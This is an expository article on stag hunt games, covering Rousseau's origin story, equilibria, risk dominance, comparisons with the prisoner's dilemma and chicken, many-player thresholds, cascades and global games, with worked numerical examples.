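# Stag Hunt Games: Coordination That Needs a Majority or a Joint Commitment

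## What is a stag hunt, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

A stag hunt is a situation in which people do best by taking a risk together, but anyone who takes the risk without enough others does worse than by playing safe. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study it as a game, a simplified description of a choice in which each person's result also depends on what the others choose. The name comes from a few lines in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) by the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

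In those lines, a party of early humans is hunting a deer. Each man understands that they must all stay at their posts to catch it. Then a hare runs past one of them, and he chases it "without scruple", caring little that his companions will lose their prey. Rousseau was describing the slow growth of society, and he wanted to show that people at this stage had only a crude idea of mutual commitments. They kept these commitments only as far as their immediate interest required, because they gave no thought even to the next day.

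The modern game is more precisely specified than Rousseau's story. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a presidential address to American philosophers, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out how much the story leaves open, such as what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. The usual version of the game specifies these details. It also replaces Rousseau's group with two hunters, who choose between stag and hare before setting out, without knowing each other's choice. In Rousseau's story, the hare turns up by chance during the hunt. The two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

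A less obvious change is in the hunter's motive. Rousseau's hunter deserts because he does not look ahead, and nothing in the passage suggests that he doubts his companions. The modern hunter does look ahead, and if he goes for the hare, it is because he is unsure of his partner. A man who prefers a hare now to a share of venison this evening will leave his post even if he is certain that everyone else will stay, so he is not in a stag hunt as game theorists now use the term.

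Political scientists still argue over the passage, largely because Kenneth Waltz, a founder of the "neorealist" school of international relations, used it in 1959 to illustrate how states behave with no government above them. Salter (2023), in *Anarchy, Scarcity, Nature*, describes the hunters' problem as a conflict between short-term individual interest and long-term common interest, which is close to Rousseau's own wording. Some object that the episode belongs to an immature stage of humanity. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, defends Waltz against this objection, arguing that he treated the episode as one example of a tendency throughout Rousseau's thought. This dispute does not affect the mathematics of the game.

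### Two stable outcomes

Suppose a successful stag hunt is worth 9 to each hunter, a failed one 0, and a hare always 5. The table gives your payoff first and the other hunter's second.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 5 |
| **You hunt hare** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 9 to 5. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 5 to 0. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either could gain by switching alone, the stag hunter from 0 to 5 and the hare hunter from 5 to 9. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither hunter chooses at random, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but either equilibrium could persist indefinitely.

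Suppose you think the other hunter will go for stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then gives you an average payoff of 9*p*, while hunting hare gives you 5 whatever the other hunter does. Stag is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. This threshold is the required confidence, which is how likely the other hunter must be to join for joining to be worth the risk.

In a third, "mixed" equilibrium, each hunter chooses at random, hunting stag with that same probability, 5/9. Each is then indifferent between stag and hare, so neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium is a poor forecast of behaviour. It pays each hunter an average of only 5, the same as hunting hare, and the two would meet at the stag only about 31% of the time. Oddly, if hares became more valuable, at 7 say, the hunters would have to hunt stag more often (7/9 of the time) to keep each other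 indifferent. It makes more sense to read 5/9 as a tipping point. Stag is the better choice for both hunters if each thinks the other is more than 5/9 likely to hunt it, and hare is better if they think the chance is lower.

### The better outcome and the safer one

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the two equilibria their usual labels in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In the example, the joint stag hunt is payoff-dominant because each player gets 9 instead of 5.

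Risk dominance compares how much you lose by being wrong about the other player. If you hunt stag while your partner hunts hare, you get 0 instead of 5, a loss of 5. If you hunt hare while your partner hunts stag, you get 5 instead of 9, a loss of 4. Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium because the loss from misplaced trust is larger. In a symmetric two-player game, a quicker test is to assume that the other hunter is equally likely to choose either option. Stag then yields 4.5 on average and hare yields 5. The required confidence that your partner will hunt stag gives the same result. It equals the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses, 5/(5 + 4), and hare is risk-dominant whenever it exceeds one half.

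So hare is risk-dominant by a fairly small margin in the running example. In Skyrms's version, a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4, so the required confidence is 75%. If a hare were worth 4 in the running example, the required confidence would fall to 4/9, and hunting stag would be both the better equilibrium and the risk-dominant one. Some writers reserve the name "stag hunt" for games in which hare is risk-dominant. Most do not, and the philosopher Steven Kuhn calls the narrower class "stag hunt dilemmas" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

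The argument that sensible players would choose stag is that both hunters know they would agree on it if they could talk, so they should be able to choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, find this less than convincing because it comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a single mind. They imagine a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but each player needs to be at least 90% confident that the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

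Their argument for risk dominance derives the even odds rather than assuming them. Suppose each hunter judges the value of a hare with a tiny private error. Anyone who saw a value above 9 would hunt hare whatever the other did. A hunter who sees a value just below 9 knows the other may well have seen one just above it, so hare is the better choice for him too. This lowers the cut-off a little, and the step repeats. The same reasoning also works upward from values below zero, where everyone hunts stag. The two chains of reasoning meet at 4.5, where a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value is indifferent between stag and hare. Above 4.5 both hunt hare, so they do so in the example, where a hare is worth 5.

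Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, while admitting that the justification was open to question. Harsanyi later changed his mind and put risk dominance first. Under a more cautious rule, "maximin", a player chooses the option with the least bad worst case, which is hare in every stag hunt, even one with a required confidence of 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a good reason to distrust this rule. Expecting the worst is sensible against an opponent who gains from your losses, but in a stag hunt the other hunter may be happy to see you do well.

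The choice is hard because of strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other players will do even when the rules and payoffs are known. Each hunter knows that the other would like to hunt stag. But neither knows whether the other expects him to join the hunt, and that depends in turn on what each thinks the other expects.

### Two neighbouring games

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested partners in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each leniency for confessing. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both confess. Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

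All three games offer each player a cooperative move (hunt stag, stay silent, swerve) and an uncooperative one, but they differ in four payoffs. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example | Stable outcomes | Everyday case |
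|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R above both T and P, and S lowest | R = 9, T = 5, P = 5, S = 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Two people rowing a boat that needs both oars |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T = 10, R = 9, P = 5, S = 0 | Both defect | A car sale in which the buyer could keep the money and the seller the car |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T = 10, R = 9, S = 5, P = 0 | One defects, the other cooperates | Two drivers meeting on a single-lane bridge, where one must back up |

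The rowing example comes from David Hume, whom Skyrms credits with several stag hunts. The textbook *Making Good Choices* gives a more familiar example, group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. T and P are equal in the running example, but either may be larger. Hare hunters might help each other, which would make P larger, or get in each other's way, which would make T larger. The game is still a stag hunt as long as both T and P are less than R.

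In the table, raising T from 5 to 10 is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and remove the good equilibrium. If you are certain that the other player will cooperate, you cooperate too in the stag hunt, because 9 is better than 5. In the prisoner's dilemma you defect, because 10 is better than 9. You also defect in chicken, where it is safe to do so because the other player will cooperate.

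This is why cooperation in a stag hunt (which economists also call the "assurance game") requires assurance, while cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once requires enforcement that changes the payoffs. The simplest kind of enforcement is a fine. Suppose anyone who defects in the table's prisoner's dilemma is fined 2. T falls to 8 and P to 3, so cooperating becomes the best reply to cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt with a required confidence of 75%. The players still have to trust each other, because only a fine of more than 5 would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did.

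When players move in turn, seeing what the other has done is enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If one hunter visibly commits to the stag today, the second hunter's best reply is to do the same tomorrow, and the first, knowing this, has no reason not to commit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that rational players should have no difficulty here. It contrasts this with another of Hume's examples, a prisoner's dilemma between two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens first would welcome help, but once he has had it, he gains nothing by returning the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

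In a stag hunt, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even without an external arbiter, and van Damme and Carlsson note that reaching it requires no binding agreement. An arbiter may well help, by making each hunter surer of the others. Writers on international relations sometimes blur the distinction between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Salter, setting out the logic of Waltz's example, writes that hunters with no external arbiter should rationally hunt rabbits, which would be true of a prisoner's dilemma.

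### When a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

People who meet in a prisoner's dilemma often meet again, and Skyrms shows that this can change which game they are in. Thomas Hobbes had already used this idea in *Leviathan* to answer a "Foole" who thought it reasonable to break agreements when doing so benefited him. Hobbes replied that such a man forgets that nobody who knows he breaks agreements will take him into a society again.

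Skyrms illustrates the reply with a numerical example. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. Each player chooses one of two plans for the whole series, "Always defect" or "Trigger". A player using Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

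With a 60% chance of continuing after each round, a series lasts 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 2.5 rounds on average. Two trigger players cooperate throughout and expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each, while two constant defectors expect 2 × 2.5 = 5 each. When a trigger player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 4 in the first round and the trigger player gets 1. Both then defect for an average of 1.5 more rounds at 2 each per round, which adds 3 to each player's score and brings the expected totals to 7 for the defector and 4 for the trigger player.

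| Your plan | Other plays trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

These are stag hunt payoffs, since each strategy is the best reply to itself. Against a trigger player, trigger earns 7.5 and constant defection earns 7. Against a constant defector, constant defection earns 5 and trigger earns 4.

This works only if the chance of another round, *d*, is greater than one half. Defecting against a trigger player gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. A series lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, so the average total loss is *d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the gain when *d* is above one half. Below that, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

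Even when the chance of another round, *d*, is above one half, trigger is the better choice only for a player who is confident enough that the other will follow it too. The required confidence is (1 − *d*)/*d*. With Skyrms's 60% it is two thirds, so a player who thought the other equally likely to follow either plan would defect. Once *d* passes two thirds, trigger becomes the risk-dominant choice, and at 90% it is worth trying against a partner who has only a one-in-nine chance of reciprocating. In Skyrms's view, the prospect of future dealings turns the problem of cooperation into a different problem without solving it, since a player who expects to meet only fools of Hobbes's sort still does best to defect.

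The result assumes that each player has only two plans, but real players have more, and can forgive a defection or cheat now and then. It also requires that each player can see what the other did, and that there is no round both know to be the last, because each would defect in that round and, foreseeing this, in the one before. Where these conditions roughly hold, a payoff table for a single encounter can mislead. Anyone who calls a long-running rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do with competition among AI developers, may be right about one round but wrong about the rivalry as a whole.

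## What changes when many people must join, and when a majority is enough?

In a larger group, a hunter has to guess whether enough others will join. Let *N* be the number of players and *k* the threshold, the number who must join for the hunt to succeed. In the running example, each stag hunter gets 9 if at least *k* players hunt stag and 0 if fewer do, while anyone who hunts hare still gets 5. In the original game, *N* and *k* are both 2.

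If you join, you need at least *k* − 1 of the others to join too. The required confidence that enough of them will is still 5/9, but how much you have to trust each person depends on *N* and *k*.

### Five hunters

Suppose you are one of five hunters, and each of the other four joins with probability *q*, independently. If the hunt needs all five, it succeeds with probability *q*⁴ when you join. That probability reaches 5/9 only if *q* is at least about 0.86. If the other four are each 80% reliable, they all turn up only 41% of the time, which is not enough.

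If three hunters are enough, you need at least two of the other four. The chance of that is the sum of the chances that exactly two, exactly three and exactly four of them join:

6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

The 6 and the 4 count the ways of choosing two people, or three people, out of four. The sum reaches 5/9 when *q* is about 0.42, so hunting stag can be the better choice even if you think each of the others will probably stay away. For any group size and threshold, the chance that enough others join is

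Σ C(N − 1, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = k − 1 to j = N − 1,

where C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from the other *N* − 1.

| Hunters needed out of five | Lowest *q* at which stag pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.86 |

A lower threshold also protects the group against a single doubter. Suppose you learn that one of the other four will certainly hunt hare. A hunt that needs all five will fail, but one that needs three can still succeed if two of the remaining three join you. For that hunt, *q* has to rise only from 0.42 to about 0.54.

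The difference between needing everyone and needing a majority increases with the size of the group. With 101 hunters, you have to be about 99.4% sure of each of the others if the hunt needs everyone, but only about 50% sure if it needs 51.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. If the other four all react to the same rumour, so that either all of them join or none do, hunting stag is worthwhile when they are at least 5/9 likely to join, whether the hunt needs two people or five. A majority rule therefore protects much better against a few people's separate doubts than against a loss of confidence that everyone shares.

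### When people who stay out still benefit

So far the benefit has been exclusive, meaning only those who joined the hunt share the stag. Often, though, everybody gets the benefit. A pay rise won by a strike, for example, usually also goes to workers who didn't strike. Suppose a successful stag hunt gives 9 to each of the five players, whether or not they took part. A player who hunts hare during a successful stag hunt then gets 14, which is 5 from the hare plus 9 from the stag.

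Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, classify such games by listing what a player gains from joining for each possible number of others who join. With five players and a threshold of three, the list looks like this:

| Others who join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining, exclusive benefit | −5 | −5 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
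| Gain from joining, shared benefit | −5 | −5 | +4 | −5 | −5 |

By their definition, a game of many players is a stag hunt if the gain changes sign once, from negative to positive. The exclusive version meets this definition, and its stable outcomes are the familiar two, in which everyone joins or nobody does. In the shared version, the gain turns negative again once three others have joined, because you would get the 9 anyway. You gain from joining only if you are pivotal, meaning your choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. The game works like a stag hunt below the threshold and like chicken just above it. Peña and Nöldeke suggest calling it "stagdrift", from "snowdrift", a common name for chicken among biologists.

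When the benefit is shared, the extra hunters who protect a majority hunt against a doubter are therefore also tempted to leave. If four join when three would do, the hunt still succeeds if one of them goes after a hare. He would lose by leaving if the benefit were exclusive, so the safety margin holds. With a shared benefit, any one of the four gains by leaving, as long as the other three stay. A unanimity rule removes this temptation because the hunt fails if anyone leaves. When *k* equals *N*, the game is a stag hunt whether the benefit is exclusive or shared, and the required *q* is 0.86 in both cases. Conditional commitments, discussed later, are one attempt to get the safety of a majority without the free riding.

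A group can still succeed despite free riding. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* that exactly the necessary number contributing is an equilibrium. In the example, if three hunt stag and two hunt hare, a stag hunter who switched would drop from 9 to 5, and a hare hunter who switched would drop from 14 to 9. But there are ten possible trios, and each hunter prefers one that leaves them out.

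*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies equilibria in which everyone joins with the same probability, a sensible focus when nothing indicates who should join. Joining is worthwhile if the benefit times the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost, so in the example that chance must be at least 5/9. You are pivotal when exactly two of the other four join, which has probability 6*q*²(1 − *q*)². This probability is highest when *q* is one half, where it equals 0.375. Because that is below 5/9, the only equilibrium of this type is the one in which nobody joins.

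If a hare is worth 3 instead of 5, joining means giving up less, so the chance of being pivotal has to reach only one third. It does so when *q* is 0.38 or 0.62. The lower value is a tipping point, and the higher one gives a stable mixture in which the hunt succeeds about 72% of the time. If the threshold stays at three, adding people makes success less likely. The best equilibrium of this type succeeds 88% of the time in a group of four, 72% in a group of five and 58% in a group of six. In a group of seven there is no such equilibrium, and nobody joins.

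Nöldeke and Peña prove that this decline is general. For a fixed threshold of two or more, a larger group has a lower chance of success and a lower expected payoff in its best symmetric equilibrium. Unless the cost is low enough, groups above a certain size have no chance of success in such an equilibrium. This supports the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are worse at furthering their common interests. If the threshold is a majority, it grows with the group, and the chance of being pivotal shrinks towards zero. When 51 of 101 players are needed, that chance is at most about 8%. However, Nöldeke and Peña's result assumes that the players are interchangeable strangers, so it does not apply to a group that can pick its three hunters by rota.

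### Tipping points in a large population

Some hunts go better when more hunters join than the minimum needed. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two of them attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. This hunt needs at least three lionesses, and four do better.

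In their model, groups of *N* form at random from a large population. Each contributor pays a cost *c*. If at least *k* members contribute (they write *M* for this threshold), the group multiplies the total by a factor *F* and divides it equally among all *N* members, including those who paid nothing. If fewer than *k* contribute, the contributions are lost. In a group with *j* contributors, the payoffs are:

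- for a non-contributor, *jFc*/*N* if *j* is at least *k*, and 0 otherwise
- for a contributor, the same amount minus *c*

Once the others have reached the threshold without him, a contributor gets back only *F*/*N* of each extra unit he puts in, so he gains by contributing only if *F* is greater than *N*. If the group would miss the threshold without him, his contribution releases the whole pot, and he receives *kFc*/*N*.

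Pacheco and colleagues then assume that people copy those who do better. The share of contributors in the population, *x*, rises when contributors earn more on average than non-contributors and falls when they earn less. Measured in units of *c*, the average advantage of contributing is

(F/N) × [P(at least k others contribute) + k × P(exactly k − 1 others contribute)] − 1,

where both probabilities are binomial, as in the five-hunter example, with *x* in place of *q*. The expression in square brackets is largest when *x* equals *k*/*N*, the point at which an average group has just enough contributors. If *F* is too small to make contributing worthwhile even there, contributors die out from any starting point. In a supplement, Pacheco and colleagues prove that there are two other main possibilities. When *F* is above this critical value but no greater than *N*, the population has a tipping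 point, and if it starts above it, contributors and free riders end up coexisting. When *F* is greater than *N*, there is again a tipping point, but everyone above it ends up contributing.

For groups of five, the formula gives these results:

| Contributors needed | *F* | Tipping point | Where the population ends up from above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 3.3 | none | nobody contributes |
| 3 | 4 | 41% | 82% contribute |
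| 3 | 6 | 29% | everyone contributes |
| 5 | 4 | 71% | everyone contributes |

In the two rows with *F* = 4, reducing the threshold from five to a majority of three lowers the tipping point from 71% to 41%, so cooperation is much easier to start. About a fifth of the population then free rides, but this is tolerable in the example because about 95% of groups still reach the threshold.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) find a similar double effect in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games*. In large populations, a minority of "zealots", who contribute whatever happens, lowers the barrier to coordination but can also reduce the level of cooperation that follows. A likely reason is that the zealots leave the others with less to do.

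If the population is no larger than the group, everyone shares the same pot, and non-contributors are always ahead by exactly *c*. People who copy the more successful will therefore stop contributing, however large *F* is. Pacheco and colleagues trace how this changes as the population grows, using groups of ten with a threshold of five and *F* = 12. In a population of 10, contributors always do worse than the rest. In a population of 20, they do better only when they make up roughly half of it. By 40, the ordinary tipping point has appeared. These results apply to people who imitate whoever is ahead, and are a poor guide to a handful of players who calculate their own interests. Someone who cares only about his own payoff would still contribute when pivotal, even though his free-riding neighbours would gain more.

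The model also assumes that, above the threshold, the pot grows in proportion to the number of contributors. Peña and Nöldeke show that when each contributor pays a fixed cost, the game can be a stag hunt if each extra contributor adds more than the last, and chicken if each adds less. Benefits that first accelerate and then level off can produce the mixture of the two games. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) adds a case in which a population can settle at either full cooperation or a stable mix of cooperators and defectors, depending on where it starts.

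*The Size of the Stag Determines the Level of Cooperation* (Schnell, Schimmelpfennig and Muthukrishna, 2021) models a hunt with more than one stag, in which larger stags need more hunters and allow the population to grow. In this model, cooperation rises when a larger stag comes within reach and falls when the next one is too far out of reach, because extra hunters then give something up without getting a larger stag.

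### When people need different amounts of company

The players in all of these games are alike, but people in real groups differ widely in how many others must join before they will take a risk. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others they would have to see join before joining themselves. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person.

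Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second. The two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter imagined newspapers attributing the first riot to a crowd of radicals and the second to a deranged troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

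Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition for a complete cascade in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or lower. The altered crowd fails this condition at *L* = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

The average threshold can be a poor guide to what a group will do. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All are eager to act, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. Granovetter modeled crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. Chance matters too. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds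 from 0% to 99% are equally common, about half of them will produce no rioters or just one.

The altered crowd could still riot. If all 100 expected everyone else to join, every threshold would be met, and nobody would have a reason to stay out. What the crowd has lost is a way of getting there one person at a time. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, makes the same point with a stag hunt in which the benefit is exclusive and each player has an individual threshold. He compares two groups of ten, this time counting the players themselves towards their thresholds:

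- 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10

Both groups have the same two equilibria in which nobody chooses at random: everyone acts, or nobody does. In the first group, the two players with a threshold of 2 can start together, and the rest will follow one by one. In the second, no set of fewer than ten players would act alone, so all ten must agree to act together.

This fragility depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let their simulated people make occasional mistakes, mostly when the number already acting was close to their threshold. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because somebody would sooner or later act a little early and keep the cascade going. Mistakes could even start a cascade in a group with no instigator, and these effects were stronger in larger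 groups. Both this study and Granovetter's are theoretical, so they show what can happen in a crowd but not how often it does.

A cascade can also stall because people do not know each other's costs. *Dynamic collective action and the power of large numbers* studies people with private costs who decide over time whether to join an effort that needs a certain share of them to succeed. Under general conditions, some people always start, but there is always a chance that participation will stop short of that share.

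A group can avoid relying on a chain by starting with a large enough core of players. De Jaegher's later article, *Endogenous thresholds and assurance networks in collective action* (2016), proposes that the core players assure one another that they will act, and everyone else takes their cue from them. The core has to be as large as the highest threshold in the group. In either of his groups of ten, the core would be all ten players. If nobody needed more than six people to act, any six could form the core, and the other four would need to hear only from them.

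## Which outcome do groups reach when they cannot talk?

Hunters who cannot talk or watch each other can base their choices only on the payoffs, which support two outcomes. Game theorists have tried to narrow these down to one. Some give each player a slightly inaccurate view of the payoffs and work out what careful reasoners would do. Others assume that players hardly reason at all, but react to what happened last time and occasionally make mistakes. Economists have also had students play stag hunts in laboratories. In some versions the students choose stag more often than the theories predict, and in others they fail to catch it almost every time.

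### Small errors about the payoffs

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that for two players with two options each, even vanishingly small errors leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

The argument sketched earlier gives a cut-off of 4.5 for the value of a hare. To derive it, suppose each hunter's estimate of that value can be up to 0.1 too high or too low, and that all values seemed equally likely to him before he made his estimate.

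1. A hunter who estimates more than 9 hunts hare, because even a certain stag is worth only 9.
2. A hunter who estimates 8.9 sees a one-in-eight chance that the other's estimate is above 9. Stag is therefore worth at most 9 × 7/8 to him, or about 7.9, so he hunts hare too. The same calculation rules out stag for every estimate above about 8.84.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so 8.84 takes the place of 9 and the calculation starts again. It rules out stag above 8.69, then above 8.55, and so on down.

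The other chain climbs from 0 in steps of the same size.

A hunter who estimates 5 knows that the hare is worth between 4.9 and 5.1, but values above 9 still affect his choice. He knows that the other hunter's estimate could be as high as 5.2, and that someone with that estimate would think his own could be as high as 5.4. The upper limit rises by 0.2 with each layer of "he may think that I think", and reaches 9 after about twenty layers. The hare's value is therefore never common knowledge, which would require everyone to know it, to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the result to this lack of common knowledge.

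People do not reason through twenty layers, and experiments on other games suggest that they rarely manage more than three. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) argues that they don't need to. A player can estimate the payoffs, assume that every possible share of the others is equally likely to join, and choose the best action on that assumption. In a wide class of games, this procedure picks the same action as the full chain of reasoning. The result is often wasteful, though. Two hunters who follow it will hunt hare whenever a hare is worth between 4.5 and 9, even though they would both do better if they both hunted stag.

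### Any number of joiners is equally likely

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for larger groups in which only those who join share the benefit. Suppose all *N* players use the same cut-off, and one player's estimate of the hare's value falls exactly on it. Each of the others joins if their estimate is lower than his. He cannot infer from his own estimate how his error compares with theirs, so his estimate is equally likely to hold any rank in the group. The number of others who join is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to *N* − 1, each with probability 1/*N*.

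The hunt needs at least *k* − 1 of the others. Of the *N* possible numbers, *N* − *k* + 1 are large enough, so the marginal player's chance of success is

(N − k + 1)/N.

Stag is the selected outcome if this chance is greater than the required confidence, which is 5/9, or about 56%, in the running example.

| Hunters needed | Marginal player's chance of success | Hare value at which players switch | Outcome when a hare is worth 5 |
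|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 50% | 4.5 | Hare |
| 2 of 5 | 80% | 7.2 | Stag |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 5.4 | Stag |
| 4 of 5 | 40% | 3.6 | Hare |
| 5 of 5 | 20% | 1.8 | Hare |
| 51 of 101 | 50.5% | 4.5 | Hare |

Lowering the threshold from five to three changes the outcome in a group of five. Requiring only a simple majority helps less as the group grows. In a group of 2*m* + 1 people, a majority is *m* + 1, so the chance of success is (*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 1), which falls towards one half. In the running example, a majority rule selects stag in groups of three, five and seven, leaves a group of nine exactly undecided, and selects hare in groups of eleven or more. In a group with an even number of members, a majority is half plus one, and the chance of success is one half whatever the size. A very large group with a required confidence of 56% will hunt stag only if the hunt needs fewer than about 44%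 of its members.

This is less encouraging than the earlier calculation for people who decide independently. Their individual surprises tend to cancel out in a large group, but they do not in a global game. If the marginal player has overestimated the value of a hare, most of the others will have lower estimates and will join the hunt, and if he has underestimated it, most will stay away.

Other theories make different assumptions about what players expect, and van Damme and Carlsson show that the theories agree for two players but not for more. Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance assumes that each of the other players joins independently, with a probability of one minus the required confidence, or 4/9 here. When three of five must join, that gives a 60% chance of success, almost the same as the global-game figure. A theory by Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen uses even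 odds for each of the others and gives 69%. Both theories select stag. A later proposal by Güth treats every group as a pair, even if the hunt needs only two people out of a hundred, so it selects hare in the running example. Van Damme and Carlsson call this independence of group size "somewhat counterintuitive".

If the number needed stays fixed, the global-game rule favours joining more strongly in larger groups. When three hunters are enough, the marginal player's chance of success rises from 60% in a group of five to 80% in a group of ten. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for players who know the payoffs but are slightly unsure how many people to expect. Again only one outcome survives, and everyone joins if the expected number is large enough. Larger groups did worse in the previous section, where everybody shared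 the benefits. In that case, extra joiners reduce the reason to join, which breaks one of the rule's assumptions.

### When the argument leaves both outcomes standing

The errors have to concern something all the players face. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that Rousseau's story suggests a different kind of uncertainty, in which each hunter may or may not come across a hare, independently of the others. Suppose the hunt needs all five hunters, and each has the same small chance of meeting a hare so tempting that he will certainly leave. In the running example, a hunter who has met no such hare should still stay at his post if that chance is below about 14%, because the probability that the other four all stay is then at least 5/9. Everyone hunting hare is also still an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty does not select between the two equilibria. Van Damme and Carlsson think both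 versions are useful and that which one to use depends on the situation.

Public information is a more common problem. Suppose a gamekeeper puts up a notice that a hare is worth 5, and the notice is more reliable than anyone's private estimate. A hunter who privately estimates 5.4 will assume that his estimate is probably high and that the others' are lower. A hunter who estimates 4.6 will assume the opposite. The rule depended on each hunter believing that he was equally likely to hold any rank in the group, and neither hunter believes that now. If the notice is precise enough compared with the private estimates, both outcomes can again sustain themselves. Critics of global games add that markets and news constantly produce public information of this kind, for example prices.

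The same logic explains why public statements can have surprisingly large effects. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets that seem to overreact when a central banker repeats what everyone already knew. A trader who hears the statement also learns that the other traders have heard it, which can be a good reason to act even if the statement contains no news.

### Selection by rare mistakes

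Two papers from 1993 approached the problem without requiring players to do any of this reasoning: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by Peyton Young. Their players respond to what others did recently and occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose 90 hunters repeatedly play the two-player stag hunt against one another. Each chooses what would have been best against the previous round's population, apart from the occasional slip. If everyone is hunting stag, about 40 people have to slip in the same round before the share of stag hunters drops below 5/9 and the rest switch to hare. Switching back to stag takes about 50 slips in the same round. If each slip has a small probability *ε*, the probabilities of these two switches are roughly proportional to *ε*⁴⁰ and *ε*⁵⁰. As *ε* shrinks, the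 second becomes negligible compared with the first, so over a long enough period the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

In general, the population ends up at the outcome that takes more mistakes to leave. In a symmetric two-player stag hunt, this is always the risk-dominant outcome. In larger groups, it is stag if the tipping point is below one half and hare if it is above. For groups of five in the running example, the tipping point is 42% when three must join and 86% when all five must, so rare mistakes lead to stag in the first case and hare in the second, as does the global-game rule. But the two approaches can give different results. If 48 of 101 people must join, the tipping point is about 47%, so rare mistakes lead to stag, but the marginal player in a global game has only a 53% chance of success and hunts hare.

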